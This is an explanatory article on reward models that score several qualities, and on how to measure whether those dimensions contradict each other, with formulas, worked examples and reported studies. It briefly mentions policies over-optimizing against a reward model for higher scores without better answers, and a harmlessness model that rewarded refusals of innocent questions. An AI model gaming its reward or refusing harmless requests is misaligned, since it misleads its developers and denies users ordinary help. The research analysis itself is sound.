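# Testing Whether the Dimensions of a Reward Model Contradict Each Other

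## Reward models that score several qualities at once

A reward model is a neural network that learns from preference judgments, made by people or by another AI system, to score how good an answer is. When developers use it to train a language model, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many reward models give each answer a single score. Others give separate scores for several qualities, called dimensions, such as helpfulness, correctness and harmlessness. These dimensions can contradict each other, because the answer that scores best on one may score worst on another, and training for one may undo training for another. Dimensional coherence is the extent to which a reward model avoids such contradictions. It has no single agreed formula, so anyone making a claim about it has to say which kind of contradiction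 they mean.

### From comparisons to scores

People can usually pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method in its title to goals that are hard to specify in this way. The method uses preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label marking which is better, overall or on one dimension. Practitioners call the better response "chosen" and the other "rejected".

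Most reward models start out as language models. The large part of the network, the trunk, turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers. A small output layer, the head, turns that list into a score. To learn from preference pairs, the model needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the chosen response scores $s_c$ and the rejected one $s_r$, the probability that a judge picks the chosen one is

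$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_c - s_r)}}$$

and the Bradley–Terry loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is $-\ln P$.

For example, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, ran a public reward model on two answers to a question about what mitochondria do in a cell. A short, accurate answer scored 1.23 and a long, inaccurate one scored −0.92. The formula converts the difference of 2.15 into a probability of 0.896 that a judge picks the short answer. The loss is 0.11 if the short answer is labelled as the better one and 2.26 if the long answer is. Two equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 with either label. The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both scores changes neither.

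Training reduces this loss by adjusting the network's parameters, the millions or billions of internal numbers that determine its output. The gradient is the direction of parameter change that increases the loss fastest, and an update is a small step in the opposite direction. The push on the two scores is proportional to $1 - P$. For the mitochondria pair, that is about 0.10 when the label agrees with the scores and 0.90 when it disagrees, so the push is more than eight times as strong when the pair is in the wrong order.

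The standard test of a finished reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer labelled as better. Random guessing gives 50%. The result depends heavily on which pairs are in the test. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language model, gives results for a reward model specialised in safety. That model ordered 94.3% of safety pairs correctly when annotators had found one answer significantly better, but 55.3% when they had found a negligible difference or were unsure.

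Developers then use the trained reward model to improve a language model, called the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and updates to the policy's parameters make the better-scoring answers more likely. The reward model and the policy are thus trained in separate rounds, each with its own gradients, and dimensions can interfere with each other in both. The reward model only approximates what people want, and Lambert warns that a policy can over-optimize against it, earning higher scores without giving better answers.

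### Labels for each quality

A single score doesn't show which qualities it was based on. The winning answer about mitochondria was both more accurate and shorter, so, as Huo and colleagues observe, one can't tell from the two scores whether the model was rewarding accuracy, brevity or both. Data with a separate label for each dimension make it possible to find out.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) built HelpSteer, a widely used dataset of this type, at NVIDIA. About 200 annotators rated responses on five dimensions, each from 0 to 4, judging each response without comparing it to another. The dataset holds 37,120 rated responses.

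| Dimension | What a rating of 4 means |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | The response does everything the user was looking for |
| Correctness | It is accurate and complete, with nothing invented |
| Coherence | It is clear, consistent with itself and easy to follow |
| Complexity | It has the vocabulary and depth of an expert in the field |
| Verbosity | It is long and detailed for what the prompt asked |

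The last two rows describe a response without measuring how good it is. A beginner may want low complexity, and an answer with a verbosity of 4 is often worse than one with a verbosity of 1.

"Coherence" in this table is a quality of the text, whereas dimensional coherence is a property of a reward model. In one worked example from the annotators' guidelines, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage on blue light, and the response merely copies the passage's first sentence. It scores 0 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness and 4 for coherence, because the sentence is perfectly clear even though it isn't a summary. A reward model could judge the clarity of texts without error and still have dimensions that contradict each other.

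The successor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), has 10,681 prompts with two responses each, and at least three annotators rated every response. Helpfulness has a correlation of 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence and 0.06 with verbosity, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. A reward model that learned these labels well should therefore produce helpfulness and correctness scores that nearly always agree, and verbosity scores that are almost no use for predicting helpfulness.

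Annotators also agreed much more on some dimensions than on others. After the researchers filtered the data, agreement was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness but only 0.43 for coherence and for complexity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some apparent contradictions between two dimensions of a reward model may therefore be only noise in the labels for one of them.

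### Three designs

The most direct way to score several qualities is to train a separate reward model for each. Meta did this for Llama 2, with one model for helpfulness and one for safety, reasoning that the two sometimes trade off and that it would be hard for a single model to do well on both. On test pairs from Meta's helpfulness data, the helpfulness model had a pairwise accuracy of 63.2% and the safety model 56.2%. On the safety pairs, the safety model was slightly more accurate, at 64.5% compared with 62.8% for the helpfulness model. Meta also trained each model on some of the other's data, so the two were not completely separate. *Llama 2* reports that including 10% helpfulness data in the safety model's training was especially useful for pairs where both answers were safe.

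Separate reward models can differ in size. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a helpfulness model with 70 billion parameters and a safety model with 8 billion. Updating one separate model does not change another's parameters, so the models can contradict each other only in their scores. However, using them means running several large networks on every answer. *LexReward* (2026), a project on legal answers, avoids this by merging its models. It trains three reward models from the same starting network, records how each one's parameters changed, and adds scaled versions of those changes to the starting network's parameters. The merged network therefore holds the changes for all three dimensions in the same parameters.

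The second design has one trunk and several heads. In the HelpSteer2 reward models, a single linear layer converts the trunk's final representation of a response into five numbers, one per dimension. These models are trained by regression, which reduces the squared gap between each predicted score and the annotators' rating. If the annotators gave a 4 and the model predicts 3, the penalty is 1. Regression ties the scores to a fixed scale, unlike the Bradley–Terry loss. Wang and colleagues point out that under Bradley–Terry, the scores for all responses to a prompt can shift up or down together without changing the loss, so a 4 on one prompt may be no better than a 2 on another.

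Ratings for each dimension are expensive and much scarcer than plain chosen-or-rejected labels. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason models with several scores often rank answers less well than models with one. Its method puts both kinds of head on a shared trunk, trains one on overall preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss and the others on ratings by regression, and adds the two losses. With the same ratings, a 7-billion-parameter model built this way outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline. Sharing a trunk can therefore help the dimensions as well as create conflicts between them.

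Whether training on one dimension can undo what the model learned for another depends on whether their shared trunk changes during training. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, kept the trunk fixed and trained only a linear layer with 19 outputs on top of it. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which scores research questions, also trains separate heads on a frozen language model. In both cases each dimension has its own trainable parameters, so an update for one leaves the others unchanged. *Pragma-VL* (2026), whose model handles images as well as text, first trains two heads and the shared trunk together, then freezes them all and trains a final head that combines the two scores. Both dimensions update the trunk in the first stage, so training on one can undo what the trunk learned for the other.

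The third design doesn't score each quality separately. Developers pool preference pairs collected for different qualities and train one head on the mixture. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* that most training pipelines reduce varied signals to a single objective in some similar way. The dimensions still exist in the data, but the output doesn't show them, so testers have to infer a contradiction by comparing the model with others.

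Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, compared reward models trained on one quality with reward models trained on two. They used Anthropic's published preference pairs, which come in two parts, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. From the same starting network, they trained one reward model on each part and a third on both. They did this for six networks with three random starts each, producing 54 reward models. The three versions differ only in their training data, so a difference between the mixed model and a specialised one suggests an effect of mixing the data.

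Some evidence suggests that a single-head reward model can also fail badly when used to train a policy. In *Pragma-VL*, a policy trained on such a model's scores performed far worse than it had before that training. This was one experiment with one 7-billion-parameter policy, so it does not show which design is best in general.

### From several scores to one

Choosing the best of several answers, or training a policy on them, normally takes a single number. A model with several dimensions therefore needs a total score, and the simplest one is a weighted sum. For the HelpSteer2 models, Wang and colleagues used

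$$\text{total} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

and left complexity and verbosity out. They picked these weights because they best separated chosen from rejected responses in RewardBench, a public test set of 2,985 preference pairs.

With the same weights, the human ratings of the blue-light summaries give the copied sentence, rated 0, 1 and 4, a total of 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6. A proper summary rated 4 on all three gets 7.6. The proper summary correctly scores higher, but more than two thirds of the copied sentence's total comes from its clarity, even though it does not do the task, and nobody who saw only the 2.6 could tell. Some other systems let the weights vary with the prompt. Others multiply the scores, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) did with helpfulness and safety in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*,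 work that went into OpenAI's GPT-5.

### Two answers to one question

Helpfulness and harmlessness diverge most visibly on requests that have both an innocent and a harmful use. Yuan and colleagues call these dual-use, and their example is a technical question about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance. In an invented, more domestic example, a user writes, "I'm locked out of my house. How can I open the front door without a key?"

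Answer A is about 300 words long. It explains how a pin lock works, which two tools a person needs to pick one, and how to use them step by step. It also explains how to slip a simple latch with a plastic card. A locked-out resident or a burglar could use these instructions immediately.

Answer B takes about 60 words. It suggests trying the other doors and windows, ringing anyone who has a spare key, and calling a locksmith, who may want proof of address. It gives a burglar nothing useful, but it leaves the resident waiting outside, possibly for hours and at some expense.

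Suppose that a reward model with two heads scores both answers from 0 to 4, where a higher harmlessness score means less risk:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A (fuller, riskier) | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Answer B (thinner, safer) | 2.0 | 3.5 |

Answer A leads by 1.5 points on helpfulness, and Answer B leads by 2.0 on harmlessness.

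## Four things that contradiction between dimensions can mean

Two dimensions contradict each other most plainly when they rank the same answers differently, as when Answer A scores higher on helpfulness and Answer B scores higher on harmlessness. Researchers also speak of conflict when two dimensions push a reward model's parameters in opposite directions during training, when training for one dimension worsens predictions on the other, and when two rewards push a policy in opposite directions. Searches of research papers and the web found no established metric called "dimensional coherence" that covers all four. Each kind of conflict has its own definition, and any one can occur without some of the others.

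### Opposed rankings

Let $r_i(y)$ be the score that a reward model gives to response $y$ on dimension $i$. Dimensions $i$ and $j$ rank two responses $y$ and $y'$ in opposite order when

$$\big(r_i(y)-r_i(y')\big)\,\big(r_j(y)-r_j(y')\big) < 0$$

For Answers A and B the product is (3.5 − 2.0)(1.5 − 3.5) = −3.0, so they form a conflict pair. A tie on either dimension makes the product zero. The conflict rate is the share of conflict pairs among all pairs without ties.

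The definition works for human labels as well as for scores. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to labels, defining a preference conflict as a pair of responses for which two objectives have different labels. The conflict rate of the labels is a property of the data, as *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) points out, so developers can compute it before training. The conflict rate of the scores is a property of the reward model, and it may be higher or lower than the label rate if the model has learned one of the dimensions badly.

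*GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a pair of responses as conflicting when neither Pareto-dominates the other. A response Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. With three or more dimensions, a pair can therefore conflict because of a single dimension that ranks the responses differently from the rest. Adding a dimension can create conflict pairs under this rule but can never remove one.

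### Conflicting gradients

Each dimension has its own loss while the reward model is learning, and each loss has its own gradient with respect to the parameters that the dimensions share. If $g_i$ and $g_j$ are those gradients, their cosine is

$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}$$

and *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) defines them as conflicting when it is negative. Suppose that a trunk had only two parameters, with a helpfulness gradient of (3, 1) and a harmlessness gradient of (−2, 2). The cosine is about −0.45. An update of step size 0.1 for helpfulness alone changes the parameters by (−0.3, −0.1). To a first approximation, it lowers the helpfulness loss by 1.0 and raises the harmlessness loss by 0.4.

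Opposed labels on a pair produce gradients that point in opposite directions when both losses depend on the same score difference. With a separate head for each dimension, opposed labels no longer guarantee this. Li and colleagues, who train a policy directly on preference pairs with a loss of the same form as Bradley–Terry, write that opposed labels make the two losses each other's negatives. That isn't strictly true, because both losses are positive. The mitochondria pair, for example, had a loss of 0.11 with one label and 2.26 with the other.

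### Interference

Interference is measured damage to predictions. One way to define it is to train two reward models from the same starting network, one on dimension $i$ alone and one on both $i$ and $j$, and compare their pairwise accuracy on new pairs labelled for $i$:

$$I_{j \to i} = \text{accuracy}_i(\text{trained on } i) - \text{accuracy}_i(\text{trained on } i \text{ and } j)$$

If a model trained only on helpfulness orders 72% of new helpfulness pairs correctly, and one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness orders 69% correctly, then adding the harmlessness data has lowered helpfulness accuracy by 3 points, an interference of 3 points. Adding helpfulness data might raise harmlessness accuracy from 70% to 71%, an interference of −1 point. The gradient cosine can't show this difference between the two directions, because it has the same value whichever dimension comes first.

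Some definitions treat the two ideas as one. *AMPED* (2025), a paper on agents that learn varied skills while exploring, describes gradient conflict as an update that benefits one task and harms another. This is correct for a single small step, as the loss increase of 0.4 shows. Over a whole training run, however, later updates may undo the harm, and a higher loss on one batch of training pairs does not necessarily mean worse predictions on new pairs.

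It is also unclear whether removing the conflict always helps. *Gradient Surgery* proposes PCGrad, a method that removes from each gradient the part that opposes another. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad depends in practice on handling the tasks in random order, and takes this as a hint that the opposing part may not always be the right thing to remove.

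### Opposed pushes on a policy

The last kind of contradiction arises when a finished reward model trains a policy. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response gets an advantage on each dimension:

$$A_i(y) = \frac{r_i(y) - \text{mean of } r_i \text{ in the group}}{\text{standard deviation of } r_i \text{ in the group}}$$

*GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a conflict as a response with a positive advantage on one dimension and a negative advantage on another. A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

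If the policy wrote only Answers A and B, A's advantages would be +1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and B's would be −1 and +1. With equal weights both totals are zero, so neither answer becomes more likely. Liu and colleagues measure how much of the signal survives this cancellation with a ratio:

$$\frac{\left|\sum_i w_i A_i\right|}{\sum_i \left|w_i A_i\right|}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of dimension $i$. (Their version adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) The ratio is 1 when all the advantages have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, it is 0.4 for both answers. This is probably the closest thing to a published formula for dimensional coherence, but it describes updates to a policy and depends on the weights.

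A related definition uses the policy's gradients. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) computes one gradient for each component of a robot's reward and treats two gradients as conflicting if their inner product, and therefore their cosine, is negative. These gradients are taken with respect to the policy's parameters, so they can conflict even if the reward model's gradients never do.

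### How they come apart

Which contradictions are possible depends partly on the design of the reward model:

| | Separate reward models, one per dimension | Frozen trunk, separate heads | Shared trunk that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed rankings | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Conflicting gradients | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| Interference | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
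| Opposed pushes on a policy | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Separate reward models share no parameters, but they can still rank Answers A and B in opposite order, and a policy trained on both will receive conflicting training signals. Tsoi and Dönmez scored some of their policies with two such models, one for helpfulness and one for harm.

*LexReward* merges its three reward models only after training, so their gradients never conflict in a shared trunk. The dimensions may still interfere without conflicting gradients, because the changes learned for one dimension may worsen the merged model's predictions on another.

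Gradients can also conflict when the labels contain no conflict pairs. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels cover different pairs, so no pair has both. A shared trunk that learns from both sets may still receive gradients with a negative cosine.

Opposed rankings differ from opposed advantages because a ranking compares two responses, whereas an advantage compares one response with the average of its group. Suppose the policy samples two poor answers in the same group as A and B, and they score (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) for helpfulness and harmlessness. The group average falls to 1.63 for helpfulness and 1.38 for harmlessness. A and B are now above average on both dimensions, so training makes both more likely, although they are still a conflict pair.

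Xu and colleagues measured the effect of group size when training a policy to call software tools. Enlarging the group from 4 responses to 64 changed whether a response counted as conflicting in 16% of cases with rewards for correctness and length, and in 27% with a third reward for format. About 88% of the responses with opposed advantages under two rewards still clearly Pareto-dominated, or were dominated by, at least one other response in their group.

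Conflict between dimensions on individual pairs may not appear in averages over many responses. Li and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness labels disagreed on more than half the pairs in one safety dataset. In *ORPG* (2026), however, the policy gradients for usefulness and harmlessness had a positive average cosine similarity through most of training. The two studies used different data and models, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to infer one measurement from the other.

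A low conflict rate doesn't guarantee that a policy will improve on both dimensions. Tsoi and Dönmez combined helpfulness with honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness in UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4, where fewer than a fifth of the response pairs conflicted. Every policy they trained on these combinations scored lower than its starting model on the dimension combined with helpfulness. Long, repetitive answers caused part of the drop, and suppressing repetition raised scores on both dimensions by 0.10 to 0.15.

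### Other meanings of "coherence"

Several papers use "coherence" for properties that have nothing to do with agreement between dimensions. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) studies temporal coherence. A reward model can produce a score after every token, which is a word or piece of a word, but ordinary training uses only the last score. The scores are temporally coherent if each one equals the expected final score given the text so far. Even a model with only one dimension can lack this property. One ordinary 4-billion-parameter reward model was 90.3% accurate on whole responses but 50.4% accurate halfway through, which is about the level of guessing. Training for temporal coherence raised the halfway figure to 78.1%. A model with temporally coherent scores can still have dimensions that constantly disagree.

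In decision theory, preferences are coherent if they satisfy certain axioms of rationality, such as the one that rules out preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing language models against such axioms without human labels, and warns that a model could satisfy all of them while pursuing terrible objectives. A reward model's total score can never produce such a cycle, because if X scores higher than Y and Y scores higher than Z, X also scores higher than Z. With equal weights, Answer A averages 2.5 and Answer B averages 2.75, so B always ranks higher, but averaging doesn't reduce the disagreement between the two dimensions.

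*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a reward function coherent if it equals the expected true reward given its own value. If such a function gives many responses a score of 3, their true rewards average 3. *VA-Judger* (2026), about a model that judges videos with sound, deals with another kind of contradiction, between the dimension scores and the verdict. The judge may favor one clip on the separate dimensions and then pick the other as the winner, even when all the dimensions agree.

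### Does the dimension have a good direction?

Opposed rankings and opposed pushes make sense as contradictions only if a higher score on each dimension is better. That assumption is safe for correctness but doubtful for brevity. Multi-attribute utility theory, which studies choices between options that differ in several respects, has a test for this assumption. Keeney and Raiffa set out the theory in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976).

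The test is called preferential independence. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, defines an attribute as preferentially independent if people's order of preference among its levels stays the same whatever the fixed levels of the other attributes. In symbols, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two levels of the attribute, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ two settings of everything else. Then, for every choice of these,

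$$(x_1, y_1) \succeq (x_2, y_1) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad (x_1, y_2) \succeq (x_2, y_2)$$

where $\succeq$ means "is at least as good as". Keeney also defines a stronger condition, utility independence, which makes the same demand for choices between lotteries. Judges who compare two finished responses face no lottery, so the weaker condition is the relevant one here.

*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) describes a diner who prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. Neither wine is better in general, so a "redness" score would have no good direction. *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (Yaman and desJardins, 2012) gives an example closer to brevity, in which an auctioneer prefers a higher price when selling and a lower one when buying. The auctioneer's ranking of prices either stays the same or is exactly reversed, depending on the task.

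Two prompts can test whether brevity is preferentially independent of the task. One asks for the boiling point of ethanol, and the other asks for a beginner's tutorial on quadratic equations. Each gets a 30-word answer and a 400-word answer, all accurate and clearly written. Most people would want the short answer about ethanol but the long tutorial, because 30 words have room for the quadratic formula but not for a worked example. The preferred length depends on the task, so brevity is not preferentially independent of it. Correctness passes the same test, since an accurate answer is better than an inaccurate one for both prompts.

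Brevity is different from the absence of unnecessary words, which may well have a fixed good direction. The claim that the short tutorial loses only because it leaves things out, and that the shorter of two equally complete tutorials would be better, is about this second quality, since no 30-word tutorial is as complete as a good 400-word one. Replacing brevity with the absence of unnecessary words is close to the remedy in *Analysis of Preference Dependencies Among Objectives* (Keeney, 1981), which is to find out why a preference depends on other attributes, then split the attribute into parts or replace it with one that depends on them less.

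The conflict rate depends heavily on which direction of a dimension counts as better. Tsoi and Dönmez trained policies towards longer answers and towards shorter ones, and the conflict rate between length and helpfulness was 0.226 when longer counted as better and 0.774 when shorter did. The two rates add up to 1 because reversing one dimension turns every conflict into an agreement and vice versa.

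Preferential independence also affects whether it makes sense to add scores. In an exchange in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022), Smith asks whether mutual preferential independence, where every group of attributes is independent of the rest, is enough to justify a sum. Dyer answers that it is, but that analysts who score each attribute separately, without asking people to trade it against another, also assume that the scores measure strength of preference. HelpSteer's annotators rated each dimension separately in this way, so a weighted sum of their ratings treats a rise in correctness from 1 to 2 as worth the same as a rise from 3 to 4.

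Two dimensions can leave a choice open even when each has a fixed good direction. Boutilier and colleagues point out that the option with the better level of both attributes must be best and the option with the worse level of both must be worst, but that independence alone doesn't rank the two mixed options, which are each better on one attribute and worse on the other. Answers A and B are mixed in this way, so choosing between them requires a judgement about how much extra risk the extra help is worth.

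## Measuring opposed preferences in the scores and in their total

The simplest way to find out how often two dimensions rank responses in opposite order is to count pairs. Answers A and B to the locked-out user's question make only one pair. Suppose that the policy writes three more answers to the same question, and that the reward model scores all five:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
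| A: full lock-picking instructions | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| B: try the windows, call a locksmith | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| C: set fire to the lock | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| D: kick the door down | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E: a flat refusal | 0.0 | 4.0 |

Five answers make ten pairs. A and B each score higher than C and D on both dimensions, which gives four agreements. There are five conflicts: A conflicts with B, and E conflicts with each of the other four because it is both the safest answer and the least helpful. C and D tie on helpfulness. Excluding the tie, the conflict rate is 5/9, or 0.56, and the agreement rate is 4/9, or 0.44.

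Papers often report a rank correlation instead. Kendall's tau is the number of agreements minus the number of conflicts, divided by the number of pairs. Leaving out the tie gives (4 − 5)/9, or −0.11. Calculated this way, tau always equals 1 minus twice the conflict rate, so readers can convert one to the other. Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its rank, gives tied answers the average of their ranks, and takes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. For these five answers it is −0.15. It gives large differences in rank more weight than small ones, so the refusal, which ranks first on one dimension and last on the other, affects it most.

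### Choices that change the result

Without the refusal, one of the five untied pairs is a conflict. The conflict rate falls from 0.56 to 0.20 and Spearman's correlation rises from −0.15 to 0.74, even though the reward model is the same. The conflict rate therefore depends on the responses as well as the reward model, and a policy that refuses often may produce a much higher rate than one that rarely does.

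The same thing happens with real data. When Tsoi and Dönmez kept only the HelpSteer pairs that fit within 512 tokens, about a third of the total, the conflict rate between helpfulness and verbosity was 0.159. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, which kept nearly all the pairs, it was 0.226. The rate between helpfulness and complexity rose from 0.148 to 0.202.

Some methods also select conflict pairs, intentionally or not. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm that chooses which pairs to have labelled, favoring those on which the policy's current preferences are most wrong. A policy can't satisfy both preferences in a conflict pair, so the algorithm picks many such pairs. They made up 58–80% of its selections from HelpSteer, 29–44% from UltraFeedback and 50–60% from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. These figures don't estimate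 how common conflict is in the datasets as a whole.

They are also high because the paper counts a pair as conflicting if any two dimensions disagree. For $K$ unrelated dimensions, each equally likely to score either response higher, the probability of at least one disagreement is $1 - 2^{1-K}$. That is 50% for two dimensions, 75% for three and 94% for five. In *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used five dimensions for generated images and found that keeping only the pairs without conflict meant discarding 82% of their data. Reports of an "any conflict" rate should therefore include the number of dimensions, and preferably the rate for each pair of dimensions.

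Human ratings from 0 to 4 often tie, and different dimensions tie on different pairs. Tsoi and Dönmez had 21,184 HelpSteer pairs with no tie on either helpfulness or correctness, but only 11,256 with no tie on either helpfulness or complexity, so the two conflict rates come from different sets of pairs. Reward model scores, by contrast, have many decimal places and almost never tie, so a lead of 0.001 counts as a preference even if it is only noise.

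One remedy is to treat small differences as ties. Jang and colleagues divided each dimension's scores into 100 bins and counted two images as tied if their scores fell in the same bin. If differences of 0.5 or less among the five answers count as ties, E no longer conflicts with B, C or D. That leaves two conflicts and four agreements, so the conflict rate falls from 0.56 to 0.33. Reporting the rate at two or three thresholds would show whether most of the conflict comes from differences too small to matter.

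A correlation computed across prompts can have the wrong sign. Suppose that two answers to an easy question have (helpfulness, harmlessness) scores of (3, 4) and (4, 3), and two answers to a difficult question have scores of (1, 2) and (2, 1). Both pairs are conflict pairs, so the conflict rate within prompts is 100%. But the correlation over all four answers is +0.6, because answers to the easy question score higher on both dimensions. A developer choosing between answers to the same prompt needs the comparison within prompts.

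The last choice is polarity, meaning which end of a scale counts as better. For verbosity, it determined whether the result was 0.226 or 0.774. Polarity is also easy to get wrong with safety scores. For some of their tests, Tsoi and Dönmez used a "cost" model, which gives more harmless responses lower numbers. A conflict rate calculated from its raw output and a helpfulness score would actually be the agreement rate.

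### From correlation to conflict rate

Many papers report only correlations. A formula converts a correlation into an expected conflict rate if the score differences between paired responses are roughly normal, that is, bell-shaped, with an average of zero. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the differences on the two dimensions, then

$$\text{expected conflict rate} = \frac{\arccos(\rho)}{\pi}$$

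The formula has a geometric explanation. Two arrows start at the centre of a page, with an angle $\theta$ between them whose cosine is $\rho$, and a random point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. Each arrow represents one dimension, and the point's distance along it is the score difference on that dimension, which is negative if the point lies behind the arrow's start. The dimensions conflict when one difference is positive and the other is negative. This happens in two wedges of angle $\theta$ each, out of a full turn of $2\pi$, so the probability is $2\theta/2\pi$, or $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$.

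The conflict rate is one half at a correlation of 0, one third at 0.5, and 14% at 0.9. Two dimensions that look nearly identical on a scatter plot may therefore still rank one pair in seven in opposite orders.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, report both kinds of figure, so their results can be used to check the formula. They used separate reward models for different qualities to score answers from a language model that they had not optimized for any of them. They report Spearman correlations, $\rho_s$, which must be converted with $\rho = 2\sin(\pi\rho_s/6)$ before the formula can be applied. This conversion also assumes that the scores are normally distributed.

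| Data and dimensions | Spearman's correlation | Agreement expected from the formula | Agreement measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness and helpfulness | −0.652 | 26.6% | 26.0% |
| BeaverTails, harmlessness and helpfulness | −0.657 | 26.4% | 26.1% |
| BeaverTails, humor and helpfulness | −0.431 | 35.2% | 35.6% |
| HH-RLHF, humor and helpfulness | −0.351 | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Reddit posts, summary quality and faithfulness | −0.191 | 43.6% | 43.6% |
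| Reddit posts, a second quality model and faithfulness | −0.185 | 43.8% | 43.8% |

All six results are within one percentage point. The harmlessness and helpfulness models conflict on about 74% of pairs, much more than the 50% expected if their scores were unrelated. Some of that conflict may not be a real trade-off. Lee and colleagues found that the harmlessness model for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference data, rewarded refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A different harmlessness model penalized the same refusals.

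The formula works badly for coarse human ratings, so it is better to count conflicts directly whenever the scores are available. Helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer have a correlation of 0.853, which gives an expected conflict rate of 17%, but Tsoi and Dönmez measured 2.7%. For verbosity, the formula gives 42% and the measured rate was 23%. For truthfulness in UltraFeedback, the formula gives 29% and the measured rate was 19%. These gaps probably have two causes. The correlations are between ratings of responses to many prompts, whereas the formula needs correlations between differences within pairs. Leaving out ties also removes the closest pairs, on which the dimensions would disagree most often if the ratings were finer.

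The formula is still useful for judging claims about independence. Miao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning*, score each action of a computer-using agent on five dimensions. All the correlations between their dimensions were below 0.47, which they take as a sign that the dimensions are independent. A correlation of 0.47 corresponds to a conflict rate of about 34%, compared with 50% for unrelated dimensions. The 34% figure is only a rough guide because two of the five dimensions take only the values 0 and 1.

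### Does the conflict rate predict a trade-off?

Calculating the conflict rate of the labels takes almost no compute. If the rate predicted which dimensions a policy can improve together, developers could identify them before training. In September 2026, Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether it does by pairing helpfulness with four other dimensions from HelpSteer and three from UltraFeedback.

They compared the conflict rate with the correlation between the helpfulness scores and the scores on the other dimension, which also takes little compute to measure. To get these scores, they had the starting model answer 400 new prompts once each and scored every answer with ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 dimensions. The correlation compares answers to different prompts, while the conflict rate compares answers to the same prompt.

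For each pair of dimensions, they then trained five or six policies with MODPO, a method that trains a policy directly on preference pairs for helpfulness and adds the second dimension through a small reward model. Helpfulness gets a weight between 0.1 and 0.9. Verbosity appears twice, once for each direction. The last two columns of the table count the policies whose average scores beat the starting model's on both dimensions, first with ordinary text generation and then with a setting that suppresses repetition.

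| Dimension paired with helpfulness | Conflict rate | Score correlation | Better on both, ordinary generation | Better on both, repetition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HelpSteer (human ratings)** | | | | |
| Correctness | 0.027 | 0.981 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Coherence | 0.067 | 0.911 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Complexity | 0.202 | 0.095 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Verbosity, longer is better | 0.226 | −0.162 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
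| Verbosity, shorter is better | 0.774 | 0.162 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| **UltraFeedback (GPT-4 ratings)** | | | | |
| Instruction-following | 0.164 | 0.879 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Honesty | 0.181 | 0.854 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Truthfulness | 0.192 | 0.810 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

These counts include even tiny gains. With ordinary generation, Tsoi and Dönmez themselves count only two of the complexity policies, and none of the policies trained for brevity, as better on both dimensions.

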